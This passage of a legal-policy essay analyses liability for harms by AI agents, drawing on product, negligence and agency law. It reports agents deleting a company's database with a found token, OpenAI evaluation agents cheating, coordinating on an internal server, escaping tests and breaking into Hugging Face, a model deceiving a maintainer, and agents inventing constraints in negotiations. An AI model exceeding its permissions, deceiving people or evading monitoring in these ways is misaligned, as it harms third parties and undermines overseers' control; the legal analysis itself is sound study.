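| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 (all users) | 100 | Practically certain |

Among users who run 100 tasks each, 99% will never see the problem, and the rest will call it a freak event. Across a million tasks, the developer can expect about 100 harmful actions, and the total will nearly always be between 80 and 120. For the developer, this is a known property of the product, or one it could have known about, since 30,000 realistic tests would probably have revealed it.

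A bottling plant that cracks one bottle in 10,000 and a model that fails on one task in 10,000 both produce about 100 failures in a million. The plant's other bottles have no crack, whereas every copy of the model brings the same small risk to every task. Giving the affected user a new copy would therefore not reduce the risk. To remove it, the developer would have to change the model or add safeguards around it, which is how one fixes a design flaw.

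Assuming an equal chance of failure each time also favours the analogy, because harmful actions tend to cluster in particular circumstances rather than occur at random. If an agent misbehaves only when a password fails, and passwords fail in one task out of 100, an overall rate of one in 10,000 means that it misbehaves in 1% of the tasks where a password fails. The rates in the 2026 testing incidents depend heavily on which tasks are counted. Anthropic's six intrusions come to about one in every 23,500 runs it reviewed, but all six occurred in one outside firm's tests. In the UK tests, Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in about one run in five.

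So the manufacturing-defect label mostly doesn't fit the trained model, though it fits other parts of an agent better. For example, a faulty installation that leaves out one customer's approval step is a defective unit in the ordinary sense. The label's poor fit with the model matters less than it might seem, because the reason for strict liability can still apply without it. Ramakrishnan notes that courts adopted strict liability for manufacturing defects partly to spare victims the burden of proof after an obvious malfunction. He accepts that the same reason might justify some form of strict liability for a model's most flagrant misbehaviour, probably as a design defect. But he would rather achieve the same result within negligence law, by letting juries infer carelessness from the malfunction.

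### What people may expect of an agent

Geistfeld's own solution is to return to consumer expectations, which he believes were the true foundation of strict product liability in the second Restatement. A safeguard would then count as malfunctioning if it performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to remove all risk, so harm alone would not prove a malfunction.

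This avoids the perfection tax, but it gives warnings a lot of weight. A developer could warn that its agent "may take unexpected actions" and then argue that nobody expected better. Expectations may also fall as accidents become familiar. Someone who has read about agents deleting several databases might reasonably expect it to happen again, but that doesn't make the next deletion any safer.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the same law in the text adopted by the legislature, specify that this means the expectations of the public at large, and add that a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Because this one test covers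 all defects, a European court would not need to decide whether a model's flaw is more like a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

The published specification fits more naturally here, because courts must consider how the maker presented the product. A promise in a specification or an advertisement is therefore evidence of the safety that people are entitled to expect, whether or not it is a blueprint. Courts must also consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and the same reasoning could apply to guardrails that a company sells as protection against destructive commands.

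### How the European directive eases proof

The directive treats software as a product, and its recitals expressly include AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another company built it. Contract terms cannot exclude liability to the victim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. However, the directive would not cover purely financial losses.

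Take a person whose agent deletes the family photographs while tidying a laptop. She must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents that the company has to compile for the purpose, and the court can require a form that she can understand. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
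- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes.
- If she still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make her case hard to prove.

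The company can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that she had asked the agent to delete the folder. Disclosure could still matter a great deal. A court must protect trade secrets, but the court would decide what to keep confidential. OpenAI controlled that decision in METR's inquiry.

The victim also does not have to work out which layer of the agent failed. If a defective model is built into another company's coding tool, both companies can be liable for the whole loss, and they can divide it between them afterwards. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the tool's design or from the tool maker's instructions. A third party's contribution, such as a host's failure to delay deletions, does not reduce the victim's compensation, although her own fault may.

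The directive contains one defence that weakens liability without fault. A company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. The company's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. The defence is unlikely to cover a failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, since a few tens of thousands of tests would probably expose it, but it might cover one that appears only in rare combinations of circumstances.

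Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and a correction published in May 2026 confirms that they cover products placed on the market after 8 December. In Germany, the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced in October that the Bundestag had passed the necessary law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes that law as covering apps, software and AI systems. Austria is late, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Directives do not normally impose duties on private companies until a country enacts them, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old law for a while.

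### Products that change after they are sold

The American definition covers defects that exist "at the time of sale or distribution", which gives developers a serious objection. The agent at PocketOS combined parts from several organisations, and that combination did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Other agents keep a memory of past sessions, and some customers train a model further on their own data. It may be unclear whether the seller supplied a defective product or the buyer made a sound one dangerous.

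Using a model does not normally change its weights. If the model tends to use any password it finds, it had that tendency when it was released, and the customer's setup merely provided the opportunity. Similarly, a car whose brakes fail only on steep hills was defective before anyone drove it on one. Developers also sell these models for use with other companies' tools and instructions, so they can hardly call such use unforeseeable. This argument is weaker when customers retrain the model or remove its safeguards, because they may have created the tendency themselves.

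The European rules deal more directly with changes to a product. The relevant moment is when the product leaves the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still update its software keeps control. It therefore cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose after sale if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so Railway's decision to extend its deletion delay would not be enough to prove the case against it.

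### Victims whom the defect rules leave out

Although the directive makes defects easier to prove, it would have done little for the victims of the incidents that prompted the debate, even if it had already been in force. It compensates only natural persons, so PocketOS and Hugging Face could not claim for their own losses. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used them privately, so a law professor's syllabus would not qualify. The developer who lost a home directory in August might recover the cost of restoring purely personal files, but not code used for work. Car rental firms that lost a morning's business would have suffered pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover without one of the listed kinds of damage. These victims would have to turn to contract or negligence law.

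Product liability may not cover agents that escape during testing. American product liability applies to products that someone has sold or distributed, and Ramakrishnan concludes that it does not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally. That excludes the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The European definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, but the company is liable only if it has placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. It is at best unclear whether running a test counts as putting a model into service.

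Some European politicians want to close this gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the recent incidents have intensified the argument over who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial release. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wants the European Commission to bring back its AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The directive covered fault-based claims, so it would have made a victim's case easier but still required an examination of what the company had done.

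## The case for treating the failure as a design choice

Supporters of the design-choice view argue that an agent's conduct follows from what people chose to reward and permit, what they connected the agent to, and what they left unmonitored. They think an inquiry should therefore examine what the company did and look for choices it could reasonably have made differently. After the attack on Hugging Face, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told AP News, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Governance Intelligence, which reprints the remark, also quotes him as saying that the AI had followed specific instructions and had not gone rogue.

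Cools is right about the safeguards but goes too far about the instructions. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack another company, and METR found agents that joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. Supporters of the design-choice view don't need the claim about instructions. They can accept that the agents did something nobody asked for, as long as people set the conditions that made it likely.

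Those conditions can be hard to see because the agent's own steps come between them and the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) write in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's independence "veils" human choices. They propose that courts use the system's observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. For example, a court would use an agent's safety features to judge how much care its makers took.

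### Where the choices lie

The table gives an example of each main kind of choice, from either the PocketOS deletion or the attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI examples come from OpenAI's technical report and accompanying blog post.

| Choice | What happened | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | OpenAI's training rewarded some agents that had cheated | Score how an agent completes a task, as well as whether it does |
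| Persistence | OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow | Reward agents for stopping when a task looks impossible |
| Permissions | OpenAI's agents shared one login to an internal server that could reach the internet | Separate logins, and a server with no outside connection |
| Approval steps | Cursor's agent deleted a storage volume without asking anyone | Approval that the agent cannot supply itself |
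| Monitoring | OpenAI did not run its reasoning-trace monitors on these evaluations | Run them, and let staff stop a run |
| Instructions | OpenAI gave its agents a short, generic system prompt | The prompt from its public products, which encourages agents to stay within bounds |
| Warnings | Railway did not make clear how much a new token could do | A notice when the customer creates the token |

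There were good reasons for some of these choices. OpenAI values persistence because agents need it for long tasks, but it also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. METR points out that any impossible tasks were unintentional, since it is not always easy to tell whether a software flaw can be exploited. OpenAI could still have given its agents an acceptable way to give up.

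### Choices by omission

Several entries in the table are omissions. An omission is not always a choice, but it is reasonable to call it one when somebody could have acted and had a reason to consider doing so.

OpenAI's response on 27 June meets this test. A security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network that day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff considered stopping the run and advised that OpenAI did not need to, though they did not know what would follow. The activity continued for another week, until the server failed.

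When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although the on-call responders had found it ten days earlier. This omission is harder to attribute to any individual, because nobody may have decided to restart despite the finding. But by leaving its reporting rules vague, the organisation had accepted that such a finding might not reach the people who needed it.

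OpenAI chose to rely on the test environment without the monitors it already used elsewhere. Failing to fix the software flaws that let the agents out was not a choice in any useful sense, because OpenAI had tested the environment and nobody had known about the flaws.

### A reasonable alternative design

American product law has a test for choices of this kind. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), as CALI reproduces it, a product is defective in design if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and omitting that design "renders the product not reasonably safe". This test avoids the main difficulty with manufacturing defects, which was that the victim had to show what the model's intended design was. Herbosch (2025) notes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that lawyers usually treat harmful AI outputs as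 design defects, because most of them stem from training rather than a faulty component.

The alternative design can keep the same model. Someone whose coding agent wiped a database, for example, could propose adding an approval step. The law firm FKKS expects claims that an agent lacked guardrails, acted without human approval when the stakes were high, or was not tested for foreseeable misuse. The alternative can also be one that only a company earlier in the chain of distribution could have adopted, so the seller of a coding tool cannot fully defend itself by saying that only the model's developer could have changed the model.

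The victim does have to describe a safer version of the same kind of product. According to the official commentary, reproduced in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, courts have not held makers liable merely for selling a dangerous type of product, such as firearms or above-ground swimming pools. So it would not be enough to argue that nobody should sell agents that can delete databases.

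Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, the Restatement's lead drafters, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they wrote section 2(b) to express a well-known test for negligence in plain words. They left out the word "negligence" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. They also report that in the great majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only if the victim offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. Keating, in *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?*, disputes that there is such a consensus and describes the law as still sharply divided between two tests.

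### The duty to warn

By the same reasoning, Section 2(c) treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe.

This rule fits the PocketOS case well. Crane did not know that his token could delete data. Railway could have added a one-line notice about this with almost no effort, and he could have acted on it. A general notice that agents sometimes make serious mistakes is much less useful, because the user cannot tell which task will go wrong.

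Herbosch sees warnings as a way to share responsibility fairly. A doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate should answer for some of the harm. But he would hold users accountable only as far as they can make an informed decision, and he doubts that a developer can fully convey the risks of a complex system. Warning users also does little to protect outsiders. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in these tests, and warning AISI's staff would not have protected the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. Since sections 2(b) and 2(c) are separate grounds for a claim, a developer that has warned its users may still be liable for an unsafe design.

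### The Hand formula

The negligence test that Twerski and Henderson had in mind comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines in New York harbour. The barge broke loose and struck a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

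Judge Learned Hand answered that the duty to take precautions depends on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). As Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, put it in algebra, a party that omits the precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000,000 tasks a year and makes a destructive error in one of every 100,000, and each error costs $50,000. The expected loss from these ten errors is $500,000 a year. An approval step that prevents 90% of them would save $450,000. This saving is the figure to compare with the cost of the step, because the remaining $50,000 would be lost either way.

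| | Step costs 20 cents a task | Step costs 60 cents a task |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the step | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Yearly loss it would prevent | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Is leaving it out negligent? | Yes | No |

At 60 cents, the developer may leave the step out, and the victims bear the whole $500,000 themselves. The break-even price is 45 cents.

Whether the design choice was negligent depends heavily on which alternative the victim proposes. Perhaps only one task in 50 involves an action that the user cannot undo. Asking for approval only on those 20,000 tasks would cost $12,000 a year, even at 60 cents each. If these approvals still prevented 90% of the errors, leaving them out would plainly be negligent.

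The answer also depends on P. If the true error rate were one in 300,000, the original step would save only $150,000, and the developer could leave it out even at 20 cents. The developer can estimate that rate from its own records, but a victim usually cannot. For a new kind of failure, there may be no reliable estimate. Herbosch lists the Hand test among the doctrines that are hard to apply to AI because it is unpredictable and opaque. The dollar figures here illustrate the reasoning, not how precisely a court could apply it.

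To be compensated, each victim must prove negligence and also show that the precaution would have prevented their particular loss. The ordinary standard of proof is "more likely than not", so this is easy if the precaution stops 90% of errors. A precaution that stops 40% of errors and costs 10 cents a task is also worth taking, because it costs $100,000 in total and saves $200,000, but no single victim could show that it would probably have prevented their loss. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which each victim would receive 40% of the loss, or $20,000.

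The barge case is also relevant to victims who could have protected themselves. The owner of the *Anna C* could recover all of the collision damage but only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking, because an attendant could not have stopped the barge breaking loose but could have called for help. Similarly, a recent backup stored elsewhere would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but it would have spared car rental firms much of the disruption that morning. On Hand's reasoning, PocketOS might have to bear part of the loss that such a backup would have avoided.

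### OpenAI's tests after the incident

OpenAI's own tests provide the best evidence that alternatives existed. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's public products. It also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect, on runs from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

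OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning traces. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This supports the design-choice view unusually strongly, because OpenAI was already using most of these alternatives in its products before the attack, namely the harness, the prompt and auto-review. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence, since OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack, but a court would still weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents in much the same way.

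The tests are weaker evidence of what would have happened in July. OpenAI's technical report calls the harness and auto-review results "preliminary", and neither document gives the starting rate for the 100-fold fall. METR did not check these results.

A company that runs thousands of agents may also face a considerable risk even if each agent is much less likely to break out in production than in testing. Suppose one agent in 100 would break out under the testing prompt and one in 10,000 under the production prompt. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of breakouts falls from 200 to two, but the chance of at least one is still about 86%. Agents that share a message board can all see what one of them discovers, although the production prompt would presumably make them less willing to use it.

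A different problem with the monitoring result is that OpenAI tested its August system, not the one it had in early July. By August, it had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour. It does not report how many false alarms the system would have raised, which affects how burdensome it would be to use. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the run continue.

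An American jury might not hear all of this evidence. Rule 407 bars a victim from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a design defect (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*). The court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). That change is clearly a later measure, but it is less clear whether a retrospective test counts as one. McQuillan (*Limiting Limited Liability*, 2023) points out that the rule does not define the measures it covers and that judges have interpreted it differently. A victim would do better to rely on precautions the company had before the incident, such as OpenAI's production harness or the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard.

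### Whether anyone chose the behaviour

Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at Anthropic or Cursor chose to delete Crane's data, so a critic could say that the design-choice view confuses choosing an outcome with failing to prevent it. But people are often responsible for the risks they choose to run, as when a driver speeds and causes a crash they didn't choose. Section 2(b) requires only that the risk was foreseeable, and California's AB 316 rules out the AI's autonomy as a defence in itself.

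Some of the risk was foreseeable. OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier, including an example of a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was much harder to foresee, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind. It probably became easier to foresee over time. Few people would have predicted anything like it in early May, but by the end of June, OpenAI's own responders had seen agents communicating through a server and probing the network.

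Agents working under the same conditions behaved differently, which seems a more serious difficulty. OpenAI quotes agents that found the message board and refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The company's choices therefore did not determine what each agent would do. A supporter can reply that those choices determined how often agents would misbehave, and that the Hand formula requires only a rate. That is a good reply for deciding whether OpenAI took enough care, but it does not explain why one agent refused while another joined. An investigator would have to examine each agent's reasoning to explain that.

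Treating the failure as a design choice can also make the problem sound too ordinary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. A list of missing safeguards can give the impression that the model itself was fine. Training rewards are design choices too, but developers know much less about which reward produced which behaviour than about which monitor was switched off. An inquiry into design choices may therefore focus on the ones that are easiest to find.

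### Hindsight

After an accident, an investigator can nearly always name something that would have prevented it, and leaving it out then looks like a choice. No company can take every precaution that someone might later suggest. The usual protection is to judge the company by what it could have known at the time. Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable when they sold the product. Likewise, P in the Hand formula is the probability of the accident before it happens.

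OpenAI's records let us apply this rule fairly. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count what one OpenAI team saw in late May as one of several missed chances to spot the activity. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not foreseeing the attack before then, but much fairer to blame it for resuming the evaluations in July.

The standard also changes over time. FKKS predicts that deploying fairly autonomous agents with little oversight may come to look negligent as the industry settles on better practices. A court would have to be careful not to apply the later standard to earlier conduct, but a company cannot rely indefinitely on a judgement that was once reasonable. AISI, for example, decided to allow open internet access when it was testing weaker models.

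### Safeguards switched off for testing

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said it had switched off its production filters to estimate the models' maximum ability, which is the usual reason for doing so. Developers need to know what a model can do before they decide how to protect the public from it, and losing that knowledge counts as part of the burden in the Hand formula.

This justifies removing only the safeguards that would distort the measurement. A filter that blocks hacking would distort it, but a monitor that reads reasoning traces and alerts staff doesn't affect the score unless someone stops the run. The system prompt is a less clear case. Telling agents to leave outside systems alone should have interfered little with the measurement, since ExploitGym was meant to test whether they could exploit one particular flaw. But the full production prompt might also have made them more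 cautious about the task itself. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and it still describes its cybersecurity tests as running without the filters.

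## The case for treating the failure as the agent's decision

OpenAI's choices cannot explain why some of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while others with the same setup refused. Supporters of the decision view look at what each agent was pursuing, what it treated as true and how it weighed its options. They claim that describing an agent this way predicts its next moves better than a list of faults does, and that a company should answer for what its agent decides to do, much as an employer answers for an employee. Neither claim requires the agent to be conscious or guilty.

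### Predicting the next incident

A list of what went wrong at PocketOS would include a token with too much power and a deletion route without a delay. Railway has since added the delay, so someone who knew only the list would expect that route to be safer, but would expect nothing in particular elsewhere. If they took Dennett's intentional stance, they could also describe the agent as trying to get past a credential problem by any means that worked. They would then expect that the agent might well look for another password or change some other system the next time a login failed, even at a company that had never used Railway.

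Whether a failure is a defect or the agent's decision affects how much a repair helps. Suppose a test environment has ten unintended exits and engineers close nine. If a faulty script always uses the same exit, and that exit is equally likely to be any of the ten, the repair has a 90% chance of blocking it. An agent that is trying to get out and keeps testing exits will probably find the tenth. The repair therefore removes most of the risk from the script but hardly any of the risk from the agent.

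Events at OpenAI loosely fit this picture. The agents had a new message board within days of losing their first. But the security staff had erased the first one without trying to close it, and a complete list of faults would also have included the fact that agents could still share a server.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, tested persistence more directly. They asked an agent to build a working web service with a login system, and obstructed it with missing software, file permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It tried other approaches, in some trials rewriting the program in another language, and almost never just repeated a failed command. It finished most often when all four kinds of obstacle were present. Gervais and Nay attribute this to the agent having to abandon a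 failing approach completely.

The experiment supports the claim that a blocked agent looks for another route, but it measured persistence at a harmless task, not willingness to break a limit. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, built and ran the experiment and did the first evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

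Knowing an agent's aim is often not enough to predict whether it will stay within limits. The agents that refused to join OpenAI's message board had the same kind of tasks as the ones that joined. To predict which would refuse, an investigator would have to know how much weight each gave to staying within limits, and the most reliable way to find out is to run an agent many times and count how often it refuses. The decision view is good for predicting what a persistent agent will try, but much weaker for predicting how often it will try something forbidden. The design-choice view is better for that.

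### How an employer answers for an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay when an employee wrongs someone in the course of work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee carefully. American lawyers often call this *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The victim must show that the employee committed a wrong and that it fell within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control.

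A delivery driver who speeds to finish a round is acting within the scope of employment, even if the employer has forbidden speeding. A driver who stops for coffee has made a detour, and the employer still pays for an accident on the way. But a driver who takes the van to another city for the weekend is on what lawyers call a frolic, and the employer does not pay for an accident on that trip.

Gervais and Nay suggest that a broad system prompt could define the scope of an agent's "employment" to include everything the agent does in service of that prompt. On this reading, the attack on Hugging Face was within scope, because the agents were trying to pass the tests OpenAI had set them. OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that it never wanted them to attack anyone.

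In the earlier example of the Hand formula, leaving out an approval step that cost 60 cents a task was not negligent, so the victims bore the whole $500,000 that the agent's errors cost each year. Under vicarious liability, the company would still leave the step out, because the step costs more than it saves, but it would have to compensate the victims.

Treating the failure as the agent's decision works only if each error would have been a legal wrong if a person had made it, because employers do not pay for an employee's blameless accidents. A court would have to compare the agent's conduct with that of a careful person who had the same information, so the victim would have to prove more than under strict liability.

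It is also unclear who the employer is. Mukherjee and Chang point out that a legal agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and an AI system has no legal capacity to do so. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, adds that developers, hosts and providers each control part of a typical agent. In the PocketOS case, Crane's company looks most like the employer because it gave the agent its work. The company would then have to compensate the car rental firms, while Anthropic and Cursor would resemble the agency that supplied the worker. The employer is easier to identify in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the harness and set the tasks. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* recommends adapting agency law to such problems step by step, arguing that nobody could design a complete framework from scratch.

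### Break-ins that nobody intended

Some of the most serious wrongs require intent. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Fraud generally requires an intent to deceive. A person who had broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would be an obvious suspect. But courts do not recognise an agent as having a guilty mind, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the break-in to happen. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in.

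According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil warned Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. In an example from a forum post, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent commits insider trading or attacks a competitor's computers, although the user asked for neither.

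In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a closely related problem. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit* on the website Techdirt, explains that under the ruling a person, not an AI tool, does the "accessing" that the hacking law covers. It is hard to work out which person. The ruling excludes the agent as a culprit, but it does not establish that any human had the necessary intent.

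Prosecuting the company instead of an individual would not solve the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* explains that American and English courts attribute crimes to companies through a human with a guilty mind, who in England must be a senior manager. Legal experts interviewed in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that anyone designed these models to hack into other networks.

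Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes how a researcher named Krook tried to map the gap in criminal liability. Krook considered 20 combinations of actors and scenarios. Only one, in which a user deliberately gets around a model's restrictions and asks for a crime, led directly to criminal liability. In ten, liability depended on a mental state such as knowledge or recklessness, and in nine there was none. Krook selected these hypothetical cases, so the count doesn't measure how often the gap will matter in practice.

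Weil's statement is too broad if it includes civil claims, because a victim can still sue a careless company for negligence. Prosecutors could also use offences that require only recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence of agents' persistence accumulates, companies will find it harder to deny that they knew of the risk. But hacking, the offence that best describes what the agents did, requires intentional access, so recklessness is not enough to prove it.

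American politicians disagree about how to respond. They and legal experts are considering existing hacking law, Federal Trade Commission rules and new statutes, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, which makes any gap in that law more important. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes them, neither bill would require a court to decide what the agent intended.

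### Substitutes for the missing intent

The most direct way to close the gap is to treat the harmful action as the agent's own decision. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable as if they had taken its actions themselves. Where liability depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. To decide this, the court would first need an account of what intent means in a machine. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to answer or avoid that question.

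In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) deny that current AI programs have intentions in the way humans do. They propose that courts apply to AI two techniques they already use for people. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of the actor's intentions. Under either approach, the people and companies behind the program would be liable.

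Ayres and Balkin also explain why proof of actual intent should matter less for AI. American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This rule protects free speech, because an easier test would frighten people into silence. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not frighten it. Ayres and Balkin conclude that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. But a lawsuit can frighten a developer, so the argument is stronger for break-ins, which have little value worth protecting, than for speech.

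Gervais and Nay think courts can treat some of an agent's conduct as intentional. Courts cannot observe a person's intent, so they usually infer it from conduct. They also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would have a court weigh five factors: the agent's autonomy, its persistence, how far its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The court could find intent only for civil claims, not criminal ones. The agent would not become a legal person, and whoever it acted for would bear the liability.

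Only autonomy and persistence are relevant to what the agent was pursuing. An opaque system that made random errors in a hospital would score highly on opacity and risk even though it had no aim. Gervais and Nay can accept this because they regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. But an engineer could not use such a finding of legal intent to explain the incident.

The second experiment shows why the question will also come up outside hacking. Two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions and regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints. A human negotiator who did this could expose their employer to a misrepresentation claim. A company that knows its agents do this will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the next case.

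Mukherjee and Chang would treat an agent's apparent goal as evidence of what its makers intended, and its predictions as evidence of what they could have foreseen. If a developer rewarded a system in training for getting around copyright protection, the reward would be evidence of intent. A goal of maximising engagement whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence.

The 2026 testing incidents expose a weakness in this method. OpenAI's agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, which OpenAI had never asked them to do, so their goal is poor evidence of the company's goal. An agent's predictions can also mislead, as when Mythos 5 warned against publishing the package. It wrote the warning only after the run had started, so the warning doesn't show what Anthropic could have foreseen when it set up the test.

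### An agent negotiates in Davos

Yao distinguishes three cases by how the agent's plan relates to the user's. In pure tool use, the user controls each step, as with a search engine, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, either the user sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent recommends a course of action and the user carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something no longer connected to what the user asked for.

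One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

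Yao would have a court check the agent's log, where it would find a goal that Heyneman had set and ordinary steps leading from that goal to the sponsorship. The case is therefore one of collaborative planning, not drift, even though Heyneman never authorised the payment. The log should also show whether the agent asked him before making a large financial commitment.

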